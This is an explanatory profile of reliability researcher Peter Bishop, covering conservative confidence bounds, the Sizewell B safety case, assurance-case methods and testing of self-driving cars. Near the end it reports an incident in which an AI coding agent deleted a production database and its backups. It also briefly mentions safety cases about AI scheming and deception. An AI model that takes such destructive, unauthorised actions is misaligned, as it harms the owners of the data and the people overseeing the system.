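# Peter Bishop on conservative reliability claims and assurance cases for machine learning systems

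## Who Peter Bishop is and the problem he works on

Peter Bishop is a software reliability researcher who studies what people can safely claim about computer systems whose failure could cause a disaster. He is a professor in the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, and Chief Scientist of Adelard, a safety consultancy within the NCC Group. He has spent much of his career on nuclear power stations. More recently, he and his colleagues have applied the same reasoning to self-driving vehicles, which rely on machine learning. In both industries, someone has to decide whether to allow a system to operate before it has run long enough for anyone to know how safe it is.

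Bishop took bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at Birmingham. He then worked in the research laboratories of the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran the power stations of England and Wales, and of National Power, one of its successors after privatisation. He worked first on process automation and later on software reliability. In the 1980s he worked on PODS, the Project on Diverse Software, an experiment with programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. He also played a large part in assessing the protection software of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, and he returns to that case repeatedly in his later papers.

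Bishop joined Adelard in 1991. The Centre for Software Reliability describes Robin Bloomfield as a founding partner of the firm. Bishop came to the university in 2001 and has shared a chair in systems and software dependability with Bloomfield since then. Bishop's co-authors on the mathematics include Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood, who founded the Centre in 1983.

### Failures, claims and doubt

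A reactor protection system rarely has to act. Welbourne explains in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that when a reading such as the coolant temperature crosses a threshold, the system must drop the control rods to stop the reactor, and start pumps and operate valves to limit the harm. Engineers call each occasion on which the system must act a demand. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. For a car, a demand might be a journey or a mile of driving.

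Software experts took some time to accept that a program could have a pfd. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recalled discussions from thirty years earlier in which experts insisted that software fails systematically, so probability did not apply. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise in use. The pfd measures that uncertainty about the world, which statisticians call aleatory.

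There is also uncertainty about the assessment itself, called epistemic uncertainty. An assessor who claims that a pfd is below 0.001 may have too little evidence or have relied on a false assumption. Bishop and his co-authors think software engineers have neglected this kind of uncertainty. They want the assessor to give a probability that the claim is true, which they call confidence; doubt is one minus confidence. The assessor's beliefs before seeing the evidence are the prior, and the beliefs after taking it into account are the posterior.

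Such claims are part of a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that the top-level claim is often a yes-or-no statement, for example that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk. A claim in this form doesn't show how much doubt the assessor has.

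### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a protection system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) were q, it would handle each demand correctly with probability 1 − q, and the chance of no failures in the whole test would be (1 − q)⁴⁶⁰². This is about 1% if q is 0.001, and less if q is higher. Bishop and colleagues express the result as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001.

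The 1% is the chance of the record given the pfd, whereas confidence, in Bishop's sense, is the chance that the claim about the pfd is true given the record. To get from the first to the second, the assessor needs a prior. An assessor who starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely will, after 4,602 clean demands, be just over 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.001. But that prior is odd for a reactor protection system, since it makes a pfd above 0.9 as likely as one below 0.1. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn against choosing priors because they are plausible or mathematically convenient, because the argument may then be internally correct and still rest on a premise that nobody can justify. In their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few prior beliefs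 and derives the worst conclusion compatible with them and the evidence.

A rule of thumb is good enough for planning a test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give the upper bound on the pfd after N demands without a failure as ln(1/α)/N, where α is the doubt the assessor will tolerate. For 99% confidence ln(1/α) is about 4.6. At a fixed confidence, a bound ten times lower needs ten times as many tests, whereas raising confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number. One test record also supports any number of claims, each at a different confidence. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, calculated that the same 4,602 demands support a pfd below 0.0005 at 90% confidence and below 0.00015 at 50%. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a reliability figure stated without its confidence.

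All of this depends on two assumptions. Test cases must occur with the same probabilities as demands in real use (the operational profile), and every failure must be detected. Both assumptions are achievable in a nuclear station. Engineers can list the events that would call on the protection system, such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and estimate how often each occurs. The right response to nearly every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down, so a wrong response is easy to spot. Both are harder to meet on public roads. Bishop and his co-authors give the example of a test in summer, which is a poor sample of winter driving. A single test car also can't visit every region where the finished fleet will run.

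If a test might miss failures, passing it many times can lower confidence in the claim it is meant to support. Littlewood and David Wright built a probability model of an argument from testing and found a set of prior beliefs under which more than 17,000 clean tests lowered confidence in the claim from 0.996 to 0.668. Confidence fell because a faulty checking mechanism would also produce a long run with no reported failures. Littlewood was not sure that such a drop would ever happen in practice, but he thought it hard to rule out.

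### Sizewell B

Sizewell B has two protection systems in a 1-out-of-2 arrangement, so either is enough to prevent harm. The primary system runs on software, and the secondary is simpler and hard-wired. Together they had to achieve a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million. According to Littlewood, the original plan was for the primary system to achieve 0.0001 and the secondary 0.001. Multiplying these figures gives the required total, but Welbourne notes that this is legitimate only if the systems differ enough to fail independently.

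In an October 1991 answer, published in the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a minister explained that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. Welbourne reports that work on the case took 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or one person-year for every 400 lines.

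Even so, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported a pfd of 0.0001 with enough confidence. A new review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that the secondary system justified a claim of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, so the plant needed only 0.001 from the software. The regulators accepted this figure based on how the developers had produced the code and on extensive static analysis, which examines a program without running it. After the reactor was licensed, testers put the final version of the software through 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,602 that the calculation requires, and the results supported 0.001 at 99% confidence. The original 0.0001 would have required about 46,000 demands.

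Littlewood reported in 2007 that nobody had recorded a software failure during the station's operation. This is only weak evidence for the claimed pfd, because a reactor that faced ten demands a year would have faced little more than a hundred by then. A system with a pfd ten times worse than the claim could easily have handled them all without failing.

The reasoning at the moment of decision bothered Bishop and his colleagues. At one stage it seemed to be roughly that the experts were reasonably confident of 0.0001, so they would claim only 0.001 and treat that figure as if it were true. Nobody had stated how confident the assessor was in either number, or how confident the regulator needed to be before signing. It was also unclear what happened to the remaining doubt. If the regulator was 99% sure of 0.001, the other 1% was ten times as large as the claimed pfd. Bishop and his colleagues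 set out to discover whether such reasoning is ever justified, and what must be given up to justify it.

### Requirements that no test can reach

Sizewell B was an easy case because a figure of 0.001 can be tested. Civil aviation rules are much stricter. They require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which regulators translate into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of thumb above, 99% confidence in that figure would take 4.6 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need more than five hundred years to complete them. Requirements this strict are called ultra-high reliability requirements, and a system could fall short of them and still pass any feasible test.

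The argument is older than Bishop's papers on it and comes mainly from his colleagues. Littlewood and Strigini made it in the early 1990s, as did Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA. For design faults, Western aviation regulators accept proof that the developers followed demanding guidelines for building and checking software, rather than requiring a statistical demonstration. Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought this inadequate, because good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable result and the industry had gathered little hard evidence of how much it helps.

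Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults, because they think doing so invites self-delusion. Others defend the existing rules on the grounds that the test is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the dispute is about which practices lead to fewer accidents, and that nobody can settle it without talking about probabilities. This seems right. It does not follow that the aircraft are dangerous. Littlewood cites estimates of about one software-caused accident in ten million hours for each aircraft system, but such estimates are made after long service, too late to inform the decision to fly.

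The decision has sometimes been badly wrong. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) give the Boeing 737 MAX as another example.

Faster computers make very long simulated tests practical, but doubt about the simulator and about the checking of results then limits confidence, and more tests of the same kind won't remove that doubt. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, accepts that testing cannot give a low enough bound for avionics, and looks for part of the missing safety outside the software.

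### Self-driving vehicles

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) say that testing alone cannot establish the safety of some systems, including self-driving vehicles. American drivers cause, on average, about one death per hundred million miles. Bishop and his co-authors cite a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

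The test is also harsh. A car as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance of driving those miles without a death, and a car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four.

Machine learning makes the problem harder because it weakens the other sources of evidence. Engineers can check conventional software against specific requirements using methods developed over decades, and at Sizewell B that kind of evidence was the basis for the decision before any statistical test. In a self-driving car, key functions come from training on data, which Bishop and colleagues write undermines the established methods of verification. The case for safety then has to rely on test driving, first in simulation and then on the road, which cannot provide enough evidence in time to show that the car meets the target. They also think nobody can assume that trying to remove a defect from a machine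 learning system will lower its pfd, although they say the same of very complex conventional systems. They propose deploying in stages, so that safe operation on a small scale supports the next increase.

Bishop's public work on AI is limited to the assurance of autonomous vehicles. Barrett and colleagues have worked on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but Bishop is not among them. In July 2026, his publication list at City St George's, University of London had no titles on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, or on catastrophic risk from AI. His papers on reactors and cars give no basis for guessing his views on either topic.

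## Setting out the safety case and what each component must show

An assessor who wants to state confidence in a claim first needs the claim in writing, together with the evidence and a reason for thinking that the evidence supports it. Bishop and Robin Bloomfield developed a method for this in the 1990s, starting in SHIP, a European research project on major industrial hazards. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) combined ways of handling software design faults with the approaches engineers already used for hazardous plant. The British nuclear industry then paid for further work, and *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) set out the result.

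### Claims, evidence and arguments

For Bishop and Bloomfield, a safety case covers only one use of a system in one setting. The writer starts with a claim about a property of the system, such as its reliability or response time. The evidence for it can be established facts, assumptions, or smaller claims that have their own evidence. The writer then gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

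The argument can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as a formal proof does. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to reach a number. A qualitative argument relies on something only indirectly linked to the property, such as the skill of the staff or compliance with a quality standard. Bishop and Bloomfield choose among them based on the claim and the available evidence.

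Suppose a company wants to run a delivery van on a fixed route at up to 20 miles an hour. A machine-learned program drives the van, and a separate, much simpler monitor reads a radar and brakes when the van is about to hit something. The company claims that the monitor is safe enough for this van on this route.

The safety case must define "safe enough" as a number. Suppose the regulator will accept one collision in ten million hours, and the driving program puts the van on a collision course once in ten thousand hours. The monitor may then fail on at most one in a thousand of those occasions, which is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. This pfd must apply to the collision courses that this particular program produces. If both the program and the radar tend to go wrong in heavy rain, a pfd measured in dry weather can't be used.

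The company can now break its claim into parts:

| What the monitor must do | Kind of argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brake whenever the radar reports an obstacle within stopping distance | Deterministic | Proof that the code meets its specification |
| Respond within 0.2 seconds | Deterministic | Analysis of the slowest path through the code; known limits on radar and brake delays |
| Fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand | Probabilistic | 4,602 realistic test demands without a failure |
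| Stay safe when mechanics update it | Qualitative | Maintenance procedures and training records |

The proof in the first row assumes that the radar reports any pedestrian, and is worth little if the radar misses one. Bishop and Bloomfield want the writer to state this assumption. The response time is an example of how a requirement on the whole system is divided into requirements on its parts. The van travels about 1.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, and the designers might divide that time into 0.05 seconds for the radar, 0.05 for the software and 0.1 for the brakes. Each supplier then has to show in a smaller safety case that it meets its limit, and the company can write this into the contract.

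A claim can also rest on two separate arguments, so that it may survive a flaw in one of them. The company might add service records from other vans to its tests. But Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, warn against expecting too much from a second argument. If each argument leaves 10% doubt, the two together will not reduce the doubt to 1%, because that would require them to fail independently. In the van's case, both might depend on the same mistaken belief about what the radar can detect.

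### Writing the case alongside the design

Bishop and Bloomfield say many safety cases are bad because developers build the system before discovering that the evidence they need is expensive or impossible to get. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, assessing the software of the reactor protection system took about fifty person-years, probably more than writing it had. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start, which cost many millions of dollars in lost income.

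They propose drafting a preliminary safety case for each candidate design and including the cost of finishing and maintaining it when choosing between designs. Their rules of thumb are to keep the design simple, avoid novelty, and make sure supporting evidence is readily available. A machine-learned driving program does badly on all three. That is a good reason to put a simple monitor beside it, since a developer could at least afford to complete the monitor's safety case.

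The case stays open after approval because some assumptions will be plausible but unverified when the system enters service. The regulator may therefore accept it conditionally and ask the operator to monitor particular areas of concern. For the van, one such concern would be the assumed rate of one collision course in ten thousand hours. If the true rate is ten times higher, a monitor that meets its target exactly will still allow ten times too many collisions.

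### Deciding which components deserve scrutiny

The monitor would probably include bought-in software, which often comes with little design documentation and with functions the buyer does not need. In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome summarised a study they carried out for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001. They recommended asking how each bought component could fail dangerously, and what would catch the failure or limit the harm.

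They applied this to DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. A failure in Microsoft Windows would cause a crash or a freeze, which the user would notice. But faulty code from the Prolog system, which held the expert system's rules, could corrupt the safety advice, so the developers checked that code with static analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests.

A year later, in *Software Criticality Analysis of COTS/SOUP*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2002) used the same idea to rank the components of a single industrial control product. They combined a structured search for hazards, based on the design documents, with an analysis of the code, without which the documents would have misled them. They gave each component an index reflecting how dangerous its failure would be and spent most of their effort on those with the highest indices.

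The ranking has a weakness, which the team took up in its next paper. It followed only the visible connections between components, which are procedure calls and shared variables. Components that share a processor and memory can also interfere with each other in hidden ways. In the van's monitor, an event logger would rank low, since nobody is hurt if a log entry goes missing. But if a faulty address makes the logger overwrite the memory that holds the braking decision, the logger is as dangerous as the braking code.

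Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003), in *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP*, searched for such hidden channels in more than 100,000 lines of C and 20,000 of assembler. They looked for things that would be wrong whatever the program was for, such as an address outside its intended range. A full proof of the kind attempted at Sizewell B would have taken too long, and the code had no formal specification to prove it against. One commercial tool could not analyse the larger part of the C code, and on the smaller part it settled only half of the possible errors, against the 85–95% that its makers reported as typical. People had to inspect much of the rest by hand. The team claimed that finding few faults raised confidence in the code as a whole, but not that the code was free of them.

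This kind of ranking is of limited use for machine learning. An assessor can use it to establish that the driving program matters more than the van's radio, but not to find the dangerous lines within a trained network, because the network's behaviour comes from training and not from instructions that an analyst can trace one by one.

### The 2010 review and what followed

By 2010 safety cases were required in several British industries. Bloomfield and Bishop attribute this partly to the defects of prescriptive rules. An operator who has taken every precaution on a list has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, whoever wrote the list seems to be at fault. Lists also go out of date and can prevent operators from adopting better practice. Regulators therefore began to set goals and ask operators to show that they had met them, an approach Bloomfield and Bishop summarize as "What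 has been achieved not how hard you have tried".

They acknowledged how far practice fell short. Engineers usually broke claims down informally and seldom made the argument explicit. Engineers often showed confidence by colouring parts of a diagram red, amber or green, but it was unclear how a red part low in the diagram should affect the claim at the top. Nobody had a good rule for when to stop dividing a claim into smaller ones. Most real cases were confidential, so outsiders could learn little from them.

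They had started work on the first of these problems. After examining safety cases from a range of industries, they identified just seven ways that writers broke down a claim. They argued that each needs a side-condition to guarantee that the smaller claims establish the larger one. For example, dividing the monitor's 0.2 seconds among radar, software and brakes works only if the three delays can be added together and nothing else takes time. They also wanted ready-made argument templates for particular industries, more attention to deliberate attacks, and cases that covered the people and organisations around the equipment.

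Much of this has since happened, mostly in work by Bishop's colleagues. Adelard's *Research papers* include three examples, none with Bishop as an author: work on combining safety with security (2013), a set of standard building blocks for arguments (2014), and Cogs (2015), a method for off-the-shelf nuclear components that keeps the main claims fixed and lets the evidence vary.

Stroud (2026), a consultant at Adelard, sets out the firm's current view in a talk, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, and thanks Bishop among the colleagues behind the work. In British nuclear practice, the justification for complex software has two parts. The manufacturer shows that it followed good practice, and an independent party tests and analyses the product. Stroud asks what would count as good practice for machine learning, and whether the independent work can go beyond testing from the outside.

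He also describes an April 2026 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups, then accurately listed the safety rules it had broken. He quotes a commentary's conclusion that no safeguard should rely on the agent to confirm an irreversible action. The van's separate monitor follows the same principle.

Stroud also covers safety cases for general-purpose AI. His example is Google DeepMind's work on ruling out harm from scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an aim its developer did not intend. Outside reviewers have since examined DeepMind's case. Stroud concludes that there is no genuine assurance without understanding. If he is right, good test results alone will never be enough for a system that nobody understands, but he doesn't say how much understanding would be enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by the safety engineers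 Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), sets out limitations in the alignment community's approach and uses established safety methods to rework that community's sketches of a safety case about deceptive models.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is the main attempt to make the arguments stricter. Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, wrote its manifesto without Bishop. Adelard's reports on assuring machine learning, the TIGARS series on autonomous road vehicles and the 2021 safety case templates, do not list him as an author either. He is connected to Assurance 2.0 through the 2010 paper, in which he and Bloomfield proposed the side-condition that the newer method depends on.

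Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of an argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Their example is the claim that a test was sound, which might rest on three smaller claims: that the check on each result was reliable, that the testers followed a proper procedure, and that they tested the software that will actually be used. These make the larger claim likely, but something else could still have spoiled the test. The step becomes deductive once the writer adds the claim that nothing else could have spoiled it, which needs its own evidence. A writer without that evidence must mark the gap with an unsupported claim, which stays in the case as a reminder.

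They are just as strict about evidence. It has to separate the claim from its opposite, and one measure that they describe does this by comparing two probabilities:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a good monitor would get through a week on a quiet test track 95% of the time, and a bad one 90% of the time. The measure is then about 0.03, so getting through the week is almost no evidence that the monitor is good. If a bad monitor would get through only 5% of the time, the measure rises to 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such figures, and think rough judgements of high, medium and low already help.

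They also ask the writer to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument may fail. A defeater can undercut the evidence, for example by showing that the tests used an old version of the radar, or it can supply evidence that the claim is false. The writer must then refute the defeater, change the system or the case, or consciously accept the remaining doubt. In one of their examples, an analyst relies on a system having "passed N tests", which almost any system will eventually do if its failures are ignored. The analyst must instead claim that the system met N successive demands without a failure, and that there were no other failures.

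The search for defeaters is partly a reply to an old objection that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has pressed. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. If so, a safety case will mostly confirm what its authors already believed, and a more elaborate one may only be more persuasive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this bias is a natural concern, and note that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late. They suggest recording defeaters from the start and having a different team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. A countercase is easier to make than a safety case, because a single strong defeater is enough.

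The reply is good but incomplete. A team assigned to find faults has a reason to look where the developers did not, but it may share their blind spots if it knows the system well, or raise irrelevant doubts if it doesn't. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby presented countercases as a new idea that had yet to be evaluated. Barrett and colleagues propose that people from outside the company challenge the case, so that the challengers at least don't share the developers' stake in the answer.

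### A trial on frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues also tried the method on a safety case for the claim that a frontier AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They expanded one fragment of the case, using invented details and probabilities, to see how doubts about the parts affect confidence in the whole.

The fragment claims that, if a new type of cyberattack appears, it will take at most seven days to detect it and take the model offline. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the model goes offline within one more. A side-claim adds that these steps follow one another without delay. Each step has its own evidence, and a further side-claim that the evidence can bear the weight put on it. This makes seven components:

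| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Its side-claim | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evidence on revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Its side-claim | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evidence on going offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Its side-claim | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| No delay between steps | 0.8 | 0.2 |

One way to combine the seven confidences is to multiply them, which gives 0.17. The other is to add the seven doubts, which total 1.5, and subtract the sum from one. This gives −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero because a probability cannot be negative.

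Adding the doubts gives the lowest confidence that the figures allow. This minimum is zero once the doubts total one or more, which does not mean that the claim is certainly false. Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume the components are independent, but only multiplication does. The sum needs no such assumption because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the total of their separate chances. The true confidence also cannot be higher than that of the weakest component, so with these numbers it could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on how far the doubts overlap. The figure of 0.17 looks more informative only because it assumes independence, which is doubtful here because the same staff and budget might support all three steps.

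Better evidence would help, but each of the seven components would need about 99.3% confidence, by either method, for this fragment alone to reach 95%. A complete safety case has many more components. Under both methods, every extra claim that carries any doubt also lowers the total confidence, even if the writer added it to close a gap and make the case more thorough.

Other methods of calculating confidence have also been criticised. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, which found that all twelve of the proposed methods it examined could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with nineteen practitioners, of whom thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one positively.

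The figures are more useful for deciding what to work on next. Barrett and colleagues consider two defeaters: doubt that monitoring would detect an attack in time, and doubt that staff would follow the emergency procedure under pressure. On their assumptions, refuting the first raises confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second raises it only to 0.20. If both take the same effort to investigate, the developer should start with monitoring.

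None of this gives decision-makers a probability to rely on. If they need one, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating the probability in the claim itself and arguing for it explicitly. Bishop does this in his mathematical work, starting from a claim such as a pfd below 0.001 and working out what follows if the assessor is only 99% sure of it.

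## Putting a number on a claim that may be wrong

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0001. The plant's engineers need a single failure probability for that system for a larger calculation. If they use 0.0001, they ignore the 1% doubt. At Sizewell B, people handled such doubt informally by claiming a pfd ten times higher and treating it as true. In 2011, Bishop and colleagues worked out what figure the assessor can safely give the engineers.

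They write y for the claimed limit and x for the doubt. The assessor states only that the pfd is at most y with probability 1 − x, since experts find it hard to give even one or two such pairs of numbers. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of all the pfds the system might have, weighted by the assessor's belief in each. To find the highest average that the statement allows, Bishop and his co-authors move every portion of belief to the worst value open to it. The confident portion, 1 − x, goes to y itself. The doubtful portion, x, goes to 1, which describes a system that fails every time. The average is then

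y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

In the example this is about 0.0101, a hundred times the claimed limit.

x and y are interchangeable in the formula, so the result is never lower than the doubt, however small the claimed pfd. An assessor who wants to pass on a figure of 0.001 based on a claim of 0.0001 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. By the rule of thumb for planning tests, this would require about 70,000 demands without a failure, some fifteen times as many as showing 0.001 directly at 99% confidence. Bishop and his co-authors found this disappointing, and thought the formula would have little practical use until the system had operated successfully for some time.

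### What failure-free operation adds

The result is so harsh because it puts the doubtful belief on a system that always fails, and a single success rules that system out. After n successes the worst place for the doubtful belief is some lower pfd, z. If z were very high, the system would almost certainly have failed by now. If it were very low, the system would do little harm. The worst value lies in between, usually near 1/n. Bayes' rule multiplies each portion of belief by the chance that such a system would survive n demands, and the average becomes

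[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

With a claim of 0.0005 and 1% doubt, the bound is 0.010495 before the system has run and 0.000573 after 50 clean demands. The z that gives the highest bound after those 50 demands is about 0.02, and a system with that z would have had a 36% chance of handling them all without failing. When the doubt x is small, it adds roughly x/(2.7n) to the claimed limit after n clean demands, so ten times as much clean operation cuts the addition to a tenth.

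The bound still never falls below y, because all the favourable belief sits exactly at y and further successes can only move the rest towards it. An assessor who said that the pfd was at most 0.0005 gave no reason to believe it was any lower. Bishop and his co-authors expected real experts to find this too pessimistic after a long run of successes. An expert could lower the limit by adding a second, stricter claim, but people are bad at judging very small probabilities.

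The alternative is to start with some prior belief that the system has no faults. A faultless system never fails, so each success is evidence that the system is faultless, and the bound can fall towards zero. If the assessor in the example puts the chance of a faultless system at 50% and keeps the same 1% doubt about the original claim, the bound after 50 demands is about 0.00032.

Bishop and his co-authors think experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a system may be completely correct than a belief that its probability of failure on demand is tiny. If a system is very simple and its designers have formally verified parts of it, they may have got it completely right. A system too complex to be correct will fail eventually, and it is hard to say how rarely. Most machine learning systems are too complex for a claim of correctness. Nobody could plausibly argue that a network trained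 to recognise pedestrians never makes a mistake, though someone might argue it of a simple monitor that checks the network.

### Newly certified systems and fall-back claims

In 2024 Bishop and colleagues applied the same reasoning to systems that have just passed certification. Suppose a regulator is 99% confident in an argument that an aircraft will suffer a catastrophic failure on at most one flight in a billion. If the argument is wrong, the regulator is sure that the rate is still no worse than one in a thousand. The bound for an early flight is

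0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the certified figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the manufacturer proved one in a trillion instead, with the same confidence, the early bound would hardly change.

Slides by Bishop and colleagues for the same conference give a plainer example. An airline is 90% confident in an argument for one accident in a million flights, and has no idea how high the risk could be if the argument is wrong. The upper bound on the probability of an accident on the first flight is then about 0.1. This is the highest risk compatible with what the airline has said, not a prediction that a tenth of new airliner types will crash on their first flight. Anyone who finds the figure absurd must know something more about the aircraft, and that knowledge belongs in the safety case.

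A fall-back claim sets a weaker limit that should hold even if the main argument fails, and it needs evidence that does not depend on that argument. If the airline can show that in that case the accident rate would still be at most one in a thousand, the bound for the first flight falls from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

The fall-back claim may also be wrong, so Bishop and his co-authors allow a chain of them, each with a probability of being true if the one before it is false. Their own example changes considerably if the regulator is only 90% sure of the limit of one in a thousand and has no further fall-back. A tenth of the original 1% doubt then has no limit, and the early bound rises from one in 100,000 to about one in a thousand. A modest claim that is nearly certain can therefore be more useful than a stricter one that is only likely. The slides recommend several fall-backs, each claiming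 less with more confidence.

Fall-back claims help only at first. After about a thousand flights without an accident, the airline's record already makes accident rates much above one in a thousand hard to believe, so the fall-back adds nothing. From then on, only more flying can lower the bound. It would take about 40,000 accident-free flights to bring it down to twice the advertised one in a million.

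Regulators already act as if certified claims might be wrong, since they have operators monitor new systems and introduce them in small numbers. But the formal argument leaves this doubt out. The slides suggest several reasons, including commercial pressure and the fact that nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives". People may accept a low probability of an accident and still dislike being told that the probability itself is uncertain. As a result, two aircraft can have the same certified figure even though an error in the argument would be a nuisance for one and a disaster for the other. Fall-back claims would show the regulator this difference. These claims need not be ambitious, since Bishop and colleagues found in 2025 that evidence for even modest levels of safety improves the early bound.

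The weak point is the source of the 99% and the one in a thousand. Bishop and his co-authors want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims have proved wrong, and how badly. Civil aviation has decades of such history, but self-driving cars have very little, so their numbers will rest mostly on judgement.

### What a strong prior buys for self-driving cars

Prior beliefs can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), writing without Bishop, used conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The standard calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer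 than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

The saving is less impressive than it seems, because most of the confidence was there before the car had driven a mile. Confidence of 90% means odds of nine to one, and 95% means nineteen to one, so the test driving only has to roughly double the odds. Starting from 10%, it would have to raise them 171-fold.

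The argument then depends on whether anyone can justify the 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. An assessor could check how many similar subsystems, verified in the same way, proved free of dangerous faults. This is sensible, but the argument then depends mostly on the subsystem, and Zhao and colleagues concede that such a prior may not be defensible for a target as strict as a hundred times safer than a human. They are more hopeful about farm and industrial vehicles in restricted areas, where the target might be one failure in a thousand miles. A 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times better would then reduce the required test to less than a thousand miles.

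A strong prior helps little after a failure. If one death has occurred, the standard calculation requires 243 million miles to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. Zhao and colleagues' calculation requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90% prior.

Software updates also reduce confidence. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's 90% prior applied only to the old version.

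### Tests that do not match real use

All these calculations assume that tests resemble real demands. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate how much the bound on the pfd can grow when they don't. They sort demands into classes and divide each class's share of real use by its share of the tests. The bound grows by a factor of at most the largest of these ratios.

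In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which supports an upper bound of about 0.001 on the pfd at 95% confidence. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to one rare class, which for a car might be driving in snow. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, its real share is 51 times its test share, and the exact bound rises to 0.040. Testers can limit this increase with relatively few extra tests if they think to add them in time. With 300 extra tests of the rare class, the bound would have risen only to about 0.0022. With 300 extra tests of all five classes, it would have stayed at 0.001 whichever class became more common by the same amount.

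The method needs a complete list of classes that do not overlap. Nobody has such a list for public roads, and extra tests cannot make up for a class that nobody thought of.

### Two channels that fail together

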